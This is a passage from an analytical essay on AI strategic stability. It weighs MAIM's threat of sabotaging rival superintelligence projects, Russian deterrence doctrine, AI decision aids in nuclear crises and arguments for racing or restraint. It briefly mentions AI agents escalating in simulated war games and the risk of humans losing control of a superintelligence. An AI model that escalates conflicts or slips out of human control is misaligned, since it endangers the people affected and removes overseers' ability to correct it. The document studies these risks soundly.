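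Even American analysts disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, called MAIM's threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is self-defence and that the bid for dominance is the coercive act. Washington and Beijing could easily have the same disagreement during a crisis.

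### Whether sabotage could stop a project

One objection is that the threat isn't credible. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the RAND commentary's argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

*Refining MAIM* (2025) also argues that sabotage would probably only delay an AI project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay as its author's own view. Developers could return to an earlier saved version of a damaged model, and operators would probably notice an attack on their hardware before it reached most of the machines. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. The essay also describes tabletop exercises in which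 people played the American and Chinese governments. The two sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects continued more slowly. The essay acknowledges that a few games are weak evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI projects are easier to disrupt than the critics suppose. Powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years, so they would not need to hit every data centre. Protecting a project would take time and money that its owner needs for the race. This is a good reply for the near future, although cutting off new chips would leave existing ones running. It weakens as developers spread their computing over more sites and improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously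 unstable.

The threat of retaliation may also deter the sabotage itself. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. A conventional missile strike could be even more dangerous, because China seems to have no long-range missile that the Americans would recognise in flight as non-nuclear, according to Delaney.

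Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out the sabotage. A covert operation may escape retaliation if nobody can trace it, but an attack large enough to halt a national project would be hard to disguise, and the victim would still have its nuclear forces. The objection is therefore weak against the threat of minor disruption, which is credible, but strong against the threat of stopping a determined great power.

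Delaney made rough estimates of the probabilities in the argument. He gave a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally, a 60% chance that it will then sabotage American projects, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down. He treated the three as largely independent and multiplied them to get about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. The inputs are guesses, but setting each at 80% would still give only about 51%.

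### When to strike

A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but progress in AI mostly comes in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which the United States moves toward superintelligence a little at a time and no single step gives China an obvious reason to act. MIRI's essay adds that even developers cannot predict how capable their next model will be, and that they often make a model more capable after its main training. A foreign government has to judge this from a distance, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

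Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating the intelligence recursion as a red line, a limit that triggers sabotage when a rival crosses it. They think disruption is clearly justified if a huge number of AI systems are designing the next generation without human help. They answer the worry that the recursion might take only days or weeks by saying that most projections give months to years, which leaves rivals plenty of time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. For example, American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the US power grid.

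The example shows that a vague threat can deter, but it differs from MAIM because both governments know when a power grid fails. If a company hands over more of its research to AI each month, a foreign government may not be able to tell whether the company has crossed the line. A government also cannot show restraint by staying behind a line if its rival draws that line in a different place.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that communication may fail. In the worst case, they say, the rival would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had gone too far. This is the weakest part of their reply, because the rival could mistake the sabotage for the start of a wider war, as could have happened with the nuclear signals that Schelling proposed to Kennedy.

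Inspections would make the line easier to monitor, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI's essay calls this circular. A government cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot see, and it would need the inspections it is demanding in order to see them. It could threaten other targets until the rival agreed to inspections, but states have reason to resist such blackmail.

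Rehman and colleagues thought the uncertainty could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the fear does not come from their proposal. But a doctrine that requires both governments to stand ready to attack on ambiguous evidence can still add to that fear, as more sensitive warning systems do in Schelling's model. The objection holds unless each side can verify what the other is doing.

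### Preemption instead of retaliation

Mazarr says that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction rested on secure second strikes, whereas MAIM makes readiness to strike first a permanent policy. Mazarr would rather rely on resilience and restraint.

Hendrycks and Khoja had already rejected this comparison in their reply of September 2025. They wrote that MAIM does not depend on retaliation and is closer to the American effort to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They also gave it a more modest goal than nuclear deterrence, since it only has to prevent destabilising projects for some years, until states can build a more stable system based on verification. Nuclear deterrence itself has worked even though its textbook assumptions have never held perfectly.

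This answers the charge that MAIM is a bad copy of nuclear deterrence, but it also means that Waltz's argument cannot support MAIM. For Waltz, a government could wait because its retaliatory force would survive an attack. A government relying on MAIM has to act before its rival finishes, since sabotage may be useless afterwards. It therefore has a deadline but does not know when it is. This violates Waltz's condition that nobody should have to fire early on a warning that may be false.

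The comparison with Iran is also weak because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States, China and Russia all do. MAIM also cannot be strategically stable in the core sense, because it needs at least one side to have an incentive to strike first. Its defenders can fairly answer that a small act of sabotage is much better than a war. But that answer depends on the sabotage staying small, which a shared escalation ladder is supposed to ensure, so Mazarr's objection still stands.

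### Racing in spite of the threat

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that no form of deterrence will hold if the first state to reach AGI wins everything. Both Washington and Beijing would know that the technology was unsafe, but each would be more afraid of the other getting it first. The essay calls this the "suicide region". A company would not build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but a state might, because its rival would share the danger and only the first to succeed would benefit from winning.

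Rehman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. They argued that a state loses its programme whether it gives it up because of a threat or ignores the threat and suffers sabotage, so it might as well continue.

Suppose a government values dominance at 100 and the existing balance of power at 40, and that a failed bid for dominance merely returns it to that balance. It should then make the bid if it has any chance of success, however small. If failure leaves it 10 worse off than the existing balance, it should try only if the chance of success is above one in seven. If failure leaves it 60 worse off, the chance must be above one half. To deter the bid, sabotage must therefore either succeed almost every time or destroy much more than the project. MIRI's essay reaches the same conclusion, arguing that because denial is unlikely to be reliable, MAIM would have to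 threaten wider punishment, which carries a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats tied to the intelligence recursion would push that state toward less risky methods, and protecting its project would use up resources. If it kept building defences and refused all demands for transparency, its rivals would also have good evidence of hostile intentions. The first two benefits are plausible, but the third is doubtful because a state that expects sabotage has an obvious reason to protect itself even if it isn't hostile. Taking that protection as proof of aggression is the mistake at the centre of Jervis's spiral model.

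The Lowy essay goes too far when it treats the race as inevitable. It assumes that governments see defeat as worse than a high risk of extinction, and some may not. A large enough shared danger can sustain restraint, as in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues. The narrower objection from Rehman and colleagues is harder to answer. They argue that a government that thinks it has a fair chance of finishing first will not stop just because it might lose its data centres.

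### Moving the red line back

MIRI's essay proposes keeping the threat of sabotage but applying it much earlier. It tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. A state must not be able to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, and rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The essay finds that fully automated AI research makes a poor red line because it comes just before the outcome everyone fears, so a small error in timing could be fatal.

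The essay would therefore draw the line at producing advanced chips, or at concentrating the computing power that the most advanced models require. This would be meant to prevent advanced AI altogether, though it would delay some of the benefits. The essay also suggests combining threats with inducements, such as a credible promise to share those benefits, and studying how American and Chinese attitudes to risk differ.

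An earlier red line would bring back some of what made Waltz's calculation easy, because a government can count chip factories and large data centres far more reliably than it can judge how close a rival is to superintelligence. It would also leave more time to correct a mistake. But governments would have to treat ordinary-looking industry as a threat years before anyone had built the system they feared. The essay asks why no state has yet threatened or carried out sabotage to stop AI progress, beyond restricting exports. Possibly neither Washington nor Beijing yet believes strongly enough in the danger. If so, an earlier red line would need more agreement between them than MAIM does.

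## The view that rivals hold different ideas of deterrence

A government can use Waltz's easy calculation to predict what an all-out nuclear war would do to its cities, but not to work out what a rival means by moving a submarine or firing one missile into the sea. Officers learn to interpret such acts from their own manuals, war colleges and past wars, which differ from country to country. On this view, mirror-imaging is a permanent source of error, because an analyst trained in one tradition will apply its rules to foreigners without noticing.

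The argument began with a dispute about limited nuclear war. In the 1970s the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, wanted Soviet leaders to believe that a nuclear war could stay limited, or at least that Americans thought it could. Snyder (1977) argued in *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a RAND study, that Soviet history, institutions and politics had produced a distinct way of thinking about strategy, which conflicted with American ideas of restraint during a nuclear war. If the United States struck a few military targets and then paused, Soviet leaders might not show the same restraint.

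Snyder attributed such differences to strategic culture, meaning the ideas, emotional responses and habits that members of a national community learn through instruction or imitation. He cautioned that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that even deep beliefs could slowly change, and that in a crisis immediate temptations and constraints might matter independently of doctrine.

### What Russia means by "strategic deterrence"

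Present-day Russia is a well-documented case. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) traces the country's concept of "strategic deterrence" through official documents. The Russian government formally introduced the term in its 2010 military doctrine, and in 2014 broadened the concept beyond nuclear weapons to include conventional precision weapons and information operations. In a 2020 policy, Russia reaffirmed its right to respond to non-nuclear threats that endanger the state's survival. The 2024 policy that replaced it aims to keep adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

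The Russian Defence Ministry's encyclopaedia defines strategic deterrence as a coordinated system of measures, some using force and some not, to keep another state from doing damage on a strategic scale. These measures continue in peace and war and can range from diplomatic signals to the use of nuclear weapons. The Russian word, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", which usually involves acting directly on an opponent, while deterrence in the English sense may require only frightening them.

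Western theorists separate deterrence from compellence, which makes a rival start or stop doing something. In *The Russian Way of Deterrence*, Adamsky finds that, at least until recently, Russian strategists tended to use one term for both. They also apply it to limited force meant to keep a war from growing. In his account, their concept depends more on action than on verbal threats. In a forum of Russia specialists on the book (Kofman, Massicot and colleagues, *Book Review Roundtable*), Dara Massicot noted that Russia has no concept matching deterrence by denial, the kind MAIM relies on.

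So a Western government that sees Russia use force is likely to conclude that deterrence has failed, while a Russian planner may think it is working. Western analysts also look for the wrong signals. Many assumed that Russia was exploiting a "yield gap", meaning it could use a small nuclear weapon and leave Washington to choose between using a much larger one and giving in. Zatsepina cites two specialists, Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, who found no such reasoning in Russian doctrine. They found that Russian planners instead counted on the United States having less at stake in a distant regional war. If they are right, building smaller American warheads does not by itself address Russia's calculation about how much Washington cares.

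The difference between the two traditions is easy to exaggerate. Zatsepina contrasts Russian ambiguity with a Western preference for transparency, but American officials have also kept their nuclear thresholds vague. Schelling's advice to Kennedy about using nuclear weapons as signals would fit under *sderzhivanie*, though Americans use a different word for the idea and do not usually think of it as something done in peacetime.

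### One crisis under two concepts

Suppose that NATO, fearing a Russian attack in the Baltic, sends American aircraft and troops to Finland. Western officials would see this as deterrence, since nobody has used force and nobody will unless Russia attacks. Russian officers would probably see it differently. *The Shooting Party* (2025), from the American research organisation CNA, reports that Russian military thinkers are particularly worried about possible US deployments to Finland and Sweden, and believe that NATO is preparing for a long confrontation.

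Moscow decides to hold NATO back before the build-up goes further. Its fighters fly dangerously close to NATO patrols and show their missiles. Such intercepts also happen in reality, and Massicot considers them too frequent and consistent to be the work of rogue pilots and treats them as a form of regional deterrence. In the scenario, the patrols continue, so Russia fires a single conventional missile at an unmanned radar station in Finland, at night, and announces that it will do nothing more if the Americans leave. Under the Russian concept, this is still deterrence, because it is a small use of force to prevent a large war.

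Deterrence in the Western sense has just failed, because Russia has attacked an ally. NATO now has to stop it from doing so again. The alliance chooses what it considers the mildest credible response and destroys the launcher that fired the missile.

But the launcher stood on Russian soil, and it could also have fired nuclear missiles. Russian leaders had meant to end the confrontation, but NATO has responded by attacking what they regard as part of a single system of nuclear and conventional deterrence, so they conclude that the war they feared has begun. Cynthia Roberts, another contributor to the roundtable, describes a 2021 study by four former senior Russian officials in which the first use of nuclear weapons is a demonstration strike on an uninhabited area. If Moscow did this now, it might expect NATO to back down, but Roberts thinks the strike would risk direct American and NATO intervention.

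NATO believes Russia broke the rules by hitting the radar station, while Moscow believes NATO broke them by answering a warning with a strike on Russia itself. Both have accurate information about every missile fired, but each now has reason to think the other is more likely to attack, which in Schelling's model brings it closer to striking first.

The radar station is the weak point in this story. Hardly any government, whatever its doctrine, would accept a missile on its territory as only a warning, and Russian leaders ought to know that. If they applied their own concept consistently, they would also recognise NATO's strike on the launcher as a limited use of force meant to hold them back. A difference in doctrine therefore can't explain the escalation without some other cause, such as the misreading of motives in Jervis's spiral model. In a chapter on Russian strategic culture, Adamsky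 warns that a siege mentality may lead Moscow to imagine aggressive intentions and overreact.

The same difficulty would affect the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, because a Russian strategist could regard covert sabotage as ordinary peacetime deterrence. Massicot suggests that if Russia was behind a series of arson attacks in Europe in 2023 and 2024, it may have been trying to deter Europeans from helping Ukraine further, though few Europeans would call such attacks deterrence.

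### What AI decision aids could add

An AI decision aid gathers data on a crisis, interprets what the enemy is doing and suggests options to a commander. Zatsepina quotes experts at a Russian Defence Ministry research centre who wrote in 2021 that AI should support decisions about strategic nuclear forces, with officials making the final choice.

Zatsepina argues that these aids would widen the gap between the two concepts. Designers have to define what a threat looks like through a system's training data or rules. If they base that definition on their own doctrine, they build mirror-imaging into the software. In the Baltic example, a Western system might classify the missile on the radar station as the opening of an invasion, while a Russian one might classify the American deployment as preparation for a first strike, and both would be working as designed. An officer with minutes to decide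 could not see how the system had reached its conclusion, and might trust it because it seemed more objective than a colleague or confirmed what he already suspected. People would also have less time to ask what the other side had meant. For these reasons, she does not think a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is enough.

Her paper is conceptual and offers no data on deployed systems. She makes no empirical claim about whether or how Russia uses AI in its nuclear decisions, and much of the Russian work is classified. She cites an experiment in which AI agents tended to escalate in simulated war games, but calls such experiments limited and stylised. Her argument gives a reason to look for the problem in real systems, though people outside the governments may never be able to do so.

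Two aids built on different doctrines would not mislead anyone, however, if each contained an accurate account of the rival's doctrine. A system trained on Russian military journals might interpret a Russian signal better than an American officer who has never read them. Zatsepina acknowledges that some researchers expect AI to help leaders understand an adversary's motives and red lines, but she says these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which are rare. That is a strong objection to systems that rivals would share, but the United States can study Russian journals without Russia's trust. A more serious problem is that the journals may be a poor guide to what Russia would do.

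### Doctrine and behaviour

Russian practice often falls short of Russian theory. Kofman says Russia has historically been strong at developing theory but much less so at implementing it, and Adamsky also points out the gap. In *The Russian Way of Deterrence*, Adamsky describes calculated moves coordinated across many fields, but a review from PRIO, a Norwegian peace research institute, describes crude disinformation, awkward attempts at sabotage and nuclear bluffs. An analyst who knows the theory well might therefore mistake disorganized actions for a plan.

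Russians also disagree among themselves. CNA's *Moscow Does Not Believe in Tears* (2024) examined the debate among political officials, military analysts and outside experts over the failure of nuclear threats in the war in Ukraine. Some of the outside experts wanted a nuclear strike on Europe and a preemptive doctrine. Some military experts proposed more aggressive signalling with nuclear forces. Analysts can't use the idea of a single "Russian way" to predict which of these groups will persuade the president.

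Where Russian policy does look distinctive, the balance of forces may explain it. *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, from the British think tank RUSI, describes how Russia developed flexible nuclear options for regional wars to offset what it saw as conventional weakness, especially against NATO. Other countries with weak conventional forces might do the same.

This kind of explanation weakens Snyder's original case most. Roberts recounts that Soviet forces could not carry out controlled, limited nuclear strikes until the 1980s, so Soviet planners had a practical reason to reject them. Snyder himself became convinced that limited options were less alien to the Soviet military than he had thought, and that interests mostly drove both superpowers. He came to call culture "an explanation of last resort" and gave *The Concept of Strategic Culture* (Snyder 1990) the subtitle "Caveat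 Emptor", or "buyer beware". Roberts adds that Moscow now wants Washington to believe that a nuclear war could stay limited, which is what Schlesinger once wanted Moscow to believe.

That reversal does not refute Snyder's 1977 study, which allowed for slow change, but it shows how hard the theory is to refute. Its defenders can credit culture when a state keeps its doctrine and say the culture has evolved when the doctrine changes. Ifri (2025), a French research institute, reports that Russian deterrence had partly assumed a weak and decaying West, and that Moscow began adjusting its approach in 2023, after Western support for Ukraine had undermined this assumption. Moscow also lowered its declared threshold for nuclear use. Culture could explain the old doctrine, but the new one looks like an ordinary response to failure.

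Snyder's definition makes the problem worse because it counts habitual behaviour as part of strategic culture, so the behaviour he wanted to explain was also part of the explanation. If Russia had massed its troops in 2022 and then withdrawn them, the same culture could have explained why it preferred pressure to war. Scholars still disagree about whether to include behaviour. A paper from NIPP (2021), an American think tank, describes this question as urgent for theorists and unimportant to everyone else. But it also matters to a government that wants to predict a rival's next move, because the government too needs to avoid assuming the answer.

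### What the defenders reply

Kofman treats strategic culture as context for decisions and does not claim that it causes them. Knowing the context can correct simplistic assumptions about what a rival must want. This claim is more modest than Snyder's and easier to defend. The essay *Strategic Culture* also defends the concept, though it concedes that the field lacks a defined set of assumptions. It argues that even a perfectly rational actor weighs values as well as material costs, and outsiders cannot work out the result without knowing those values. This point applies to the payoff tables used to model first strikes. They give a threshold for attacking only after someone has scored the outcomes, and an analyst who uses his own values to score them for a rival is mirror-imaging.

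Defenders also have a recent example in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Before February 2022, many Western scholars argued that Russia would not invade because the costs would obviously outweigh the gains. Michael Petersen, the fourth contributor to the roundtable, points out that Russian leaders had the same information and invaded anyway. Kofman admits that he and other analysts also filled gaps in their knowledge of the Russian plan with what made sense to them, and that the real campaign looked very different.

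This is good evidence that mirror-imaging leads experts into serious mistakes, but weaker evidence that a distinct national culture explains those mistakes. Russian leaders expected a quick victory, and Kofman notes that American leaders made a similar misjudgement before invading Iraq in 2003. In 2022, an analyst who knew nothing about *sderzhivanie* and assumed only that governments are often overconfident would have done better than one who assumed careful calculation.

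The critics point out that states with different doctrines have avoided nuclear war for eighty years. Roberts thinks that leaders of the major nuclear powers share a few beliefs about how terrible such a war would be, and that these beliefs make them cautious in a crisis. Nikita Khrushchev took a gamble by secretly putting missiles in Cuba, but backed down once the Americans found them. He told his officers that the party leadership rejected war because the enemy would always be able to retaliate. Vladimir Putin said in 2023 that a third world war would have no winners. In the roundtable, published in 2024, Roberts found no evidence that Russia had raised its nuclear readiness beyond the first administrative step, despite its threats over Ukraine.

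Zatsepina accepts that deterrence has held so far. She worries about inadvertent escalation, and rivals who both fear nuclear war could still misread a missile strike on a radar station. However, if different doctrines made misreadings very dangerous, the long record of close intercepts and nuclear threats would probably contain more disasters. The record is more consistent with a modest added risk, although the size of that risk cannot be determined from the absence of a nuclear war.

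The war in Ukraine has produced a misunderstanding that may be growing. Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, argues that Russian nuclear signalling has lost much of its power to shape Western policy. Many Russian officials and experts agree that the signalling is failing, and Roberts recounts that some of them have urged the Kremlin to move further up the escalation ladder. If Western governments learn to ignore Russian warnings while Russian strategists conclude that warnings must be more violent to be noticed, the next warning could be much more dangerous than either side expects.

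## The views that safety lies in resilience and restraint, or in a lasting lead

A government is most likely to act on a misread warning if it thinks waiting will leave it helpless. Two groups of writers, most of them American, propose opposite ways to remove that pressure. One group wants the United States to stop trying to win the AI race outright, reassure China, and make itself hard to hurt regardless of which country is ahead. The other wants the United States to build a lead so large and durable that no rival could gain by challenging it.

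### How a race could defeat itself

People who argue for racing to superintelligence usually assume that whoever builds it first gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, put their own survival first and know what is at stake. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) defend neither assumption, but argue that anyone who holds both should refuse to race.

Their first reason is the risk of war. A system would give a decisive advantage only if it could defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see the project as a threat to its existence and have to stop it before it was finished. The rival might try a cyberattack or a conventional strike and hope to keep the war limited.

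Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk that its rival attacks. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might hide its project, but the construction, energy use and supply chains would probably give it away. Or the rival might expect to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Better security against spies would not solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it could not keep up by stealing the work.

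Even a country that avoided war would risk losing control of its AI system. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement or intervene in time. That leap would leave developers the least time to learn to control the system. If they did control it, a handful of people would command something stronger than any army, including their own country's, and a coup would become much easier.

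The argument does not apply to anyone who wants better AI for ordinary economic and military reasons. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. The argument's claim about war is also less certain than it looks. The RAND critics of MAIM argued that neither country can hit enough targets to stop the other's programme without using nuclear weapons. If they are right, a frightened rival may decide that an attack is pointless.

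Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, which is the same game that Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In their example, each government gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. They therefore think that a treaty could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

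The threshold is that low because being left behind (0) is hardly worse than racing together (1). But on their own assumptions, a country left behind is at its rival's mercy. If that outcome scores −20 and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 72%. If racing together would be just as ruinous for both countries, and so also scores −20, holding back is again the better choice, however small the chance that the rival does too. So the case for restraint depends on whether governments believe that a race would be about as bad as losing it.

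In another of their examples, a government doesn't believe this. It sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision without changing the government's values or its opinion of China.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming such well-informed leaders. Their three risks are that the United States could lose the race, that the race could start a war, and that humanity could lose control of what it builds. They suspect many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but also make leaders careless about controlling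 it.

They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders might do so again if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A race would also add to tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

### Surviving a rival's lead

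Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with years of testing and manufacturing between a discovery and its use. If so, one country could not suddenly dominate the rest. He worries more about a growing number of separate dangers, such as an engineered pathogen, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, or a model that causes harm unprompted.

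His proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements. The first is restraint and reassurance. Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and work together on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. The second element is intelligence. The United States would learn as much as it could about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and get better at tracing attacks and detecting a loss of control.

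The third element is enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. The fourth, which Mazarr considers the most important, is resilience. It covers the AI industry itself, through dispersal, concealment, hardening, active defences and spare capacity. It also covers the rest of society, through better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice at keeping essential services running during a disruption. He wants resilience to serve the same purpose as a secure second strike, so that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation.

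Rivals would give up little by trying Mazarr's plan if he is right that progress will be gradual, because a promise not to attack is easy to keep when there is little reason to attack. He acknowledges that leaders might think differently if a single, profound threshold appeared. In that case, rivals would find the promise hardest to believe when it mattered most.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy meant to avert disaster whichever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it. They draw on nuclear strategy, in which a force that can ride out an attack does not have to launch on a warning that may be false, and apply the idea to the whole transition to AGI. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop the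 means to counter a rival's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons.

The earlier example of preventive war shows why this might help. The declining country attacked because it expected 4 units from war and only the first year's 1 unit from peace. If it could count on keeping more than a third of the stake in each of the other nine years, peace would be worth more than 4, and it would have no reason to attack, even if it could not match its rival or believe the rival's promises.

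It is uncertain whether any preparation could guarantee that third. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post about the RAND paper, objects that if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, a country that rode out the transition might only delay becoming strategically irrelevant. It also predicts that dispersal and duplicate facilities would slow innovation, though a government may accept that in return for resilience. The first objection is more serious, because a data centre that survives an attack may hold models that are already years out of date, whereas a surviving arsenal can still do what it was built to do. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy works best if a rival's lead is large but limited.

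### The case for staying ahead

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that limiting a technology would not change the conflict between the United States and China, because the two countries want different world orders and their weapons and technologies serve those aims. They also argue that limits would be unfair in practice, because American law would make the United States comply while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and to the Soviet record on arms control. Because China is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, they think an agreement to slow down would help it catch up.

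They also argue that nobody could verify the limits. Within a single day, one model can do a lawyer's paperwork, write fraudulent emails and help a biologist design proteins, and an inspector would find nothing changed. (They say that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section that makes this argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.) Instead of agreeing limits, they would deny China the inputs to AI, including chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and skilled people. They want the United States to go "as quickly as possible" to keep its technical superiority and its escalation dominance, the ability to beat a rival at every level of violence so that the rival gains nothing by escalating.

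Dodge and Hochberg's policy has a verification problem too. They report that Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers containing restricted chips, and that Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking such chips through cloud services. If governments can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, they can probably track them well enough to support a treaty. If they can't, some chips will get past the embargo. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that an imperfect embargo still slows China down, whereas a treaty that can be evaded slows only the side that obeys it. This is a fair reply, but it holds only if China is the side that cheats. They also cite estimates that the United States will lose half its hold on these inputs every five to ten years.

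An old argument, which they do not make, holds that equality is dangerous in itself. The American political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in *World Politics* (1958) that a great war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger has nearly caught up with the leader. AI might make this worse, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, warn that two countries could go to war with each expecting to win. A wide and obvious gap would make that mistake less likely.

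Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues for both a lead and caution. After the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the performance of leading American models at lower cost in early 2025, he concluded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that limits on chip sales to China had become even more important. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that of the factors within American control that could let China close the gap, access to advanced chips and chip-making tools was the most significant. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules for AI, and that the democracies' main task now is to avoid squandering their advantage. Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls that hold back its Chinese competitors.

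A large lead could let an AI developer be more cautious, because it could stop to test its systems without falling behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument early, in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He wrote that every month of lead would matter for safety, and proposed using part of the lead for extra safety work while AI was improving fastest. A developer a year ahead could take six months for this work, but one a week ahead could take almost no time.

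However, an American lead over China does not give an American company this freedom if another American company is only a month behind. Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* addresses this problem. According to the news agency ANI, it called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Together, these positions imply that one restrained leader is safer than two equal rivals who are afraid to slow down.

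The US government has embraced the goal of a lasting lead without much restraint. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* quotes President Trump declaring that America "is going to win" the AI race, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance told other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. But winning can mean different things. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, while Katzke and Futerman judged that most of Washington wanted a general technological advantage.

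Dodge and Hochberg also think American policy has been too inconsistent. They complain that the 2025 AI Action Plan mentions China only twice, and the government has since allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips in China under some conditions.

### Whether a rival would believe reassurance

Mazarr thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and treats promises as a base for further steps. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that promises would do much, since no realistic penalty for breaking one could matter more to a state than its survival. They rely on verification, which would let each side see that it had no reason to start racing. Each year in which both sides complied would make it easier to believe that they would comply the next year.

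Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because the access needed to prove compliance also exposes military secrets. The problem is worst when a technology is spread throughout the economy and its military and civilian uses look alike. AI in general fits this description, and Katzke and Futerman agree with Dodge and Hochberg that a treaty covering all of AI would probably fail.

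Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an exception, because training it would require the very largest data centres, which are easy to observe, and no economy yet depends on it. Dodge and Hochberg's example of the versatile model does not answer this, because it concerns how people use a finished system, not how they build one. Katzke and Futerman concede that the exception would disappear if developers learned to train such systems across many smaller sites or with far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make this possible in the long run, so a treaty of this kind might work only for a time.

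Supporters of a lead face the same difficulty. If Chinese promises are worthless because nothing enforces them, Chinese leaders have little reason to believe that the United States would stay restrained once it had a decisive advantage. Dodge and Hochberg would probably reply that American institutions hold the government to its agreements. That may be true while a treaty is in force, but the United States can lawfully leave a treaty, as it left the 1972 agreement on missile defences in 2002.

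Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing safety techniques as a form of reassurance that needs less trust. Chinese engineers could test an American technique for themselves, whatever they thought of American motives. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a country that discovers how to control one has good reason to share the method. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

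The comparison is imperfect because a lock on a warhead only restrains its owner, while a method that makes an AI system reliably obedient also makes it a better weapon. An American government that feared Chinese military AI might therefore refuse to share the most useful methods.

### Whether a lead calms or frightens a rival

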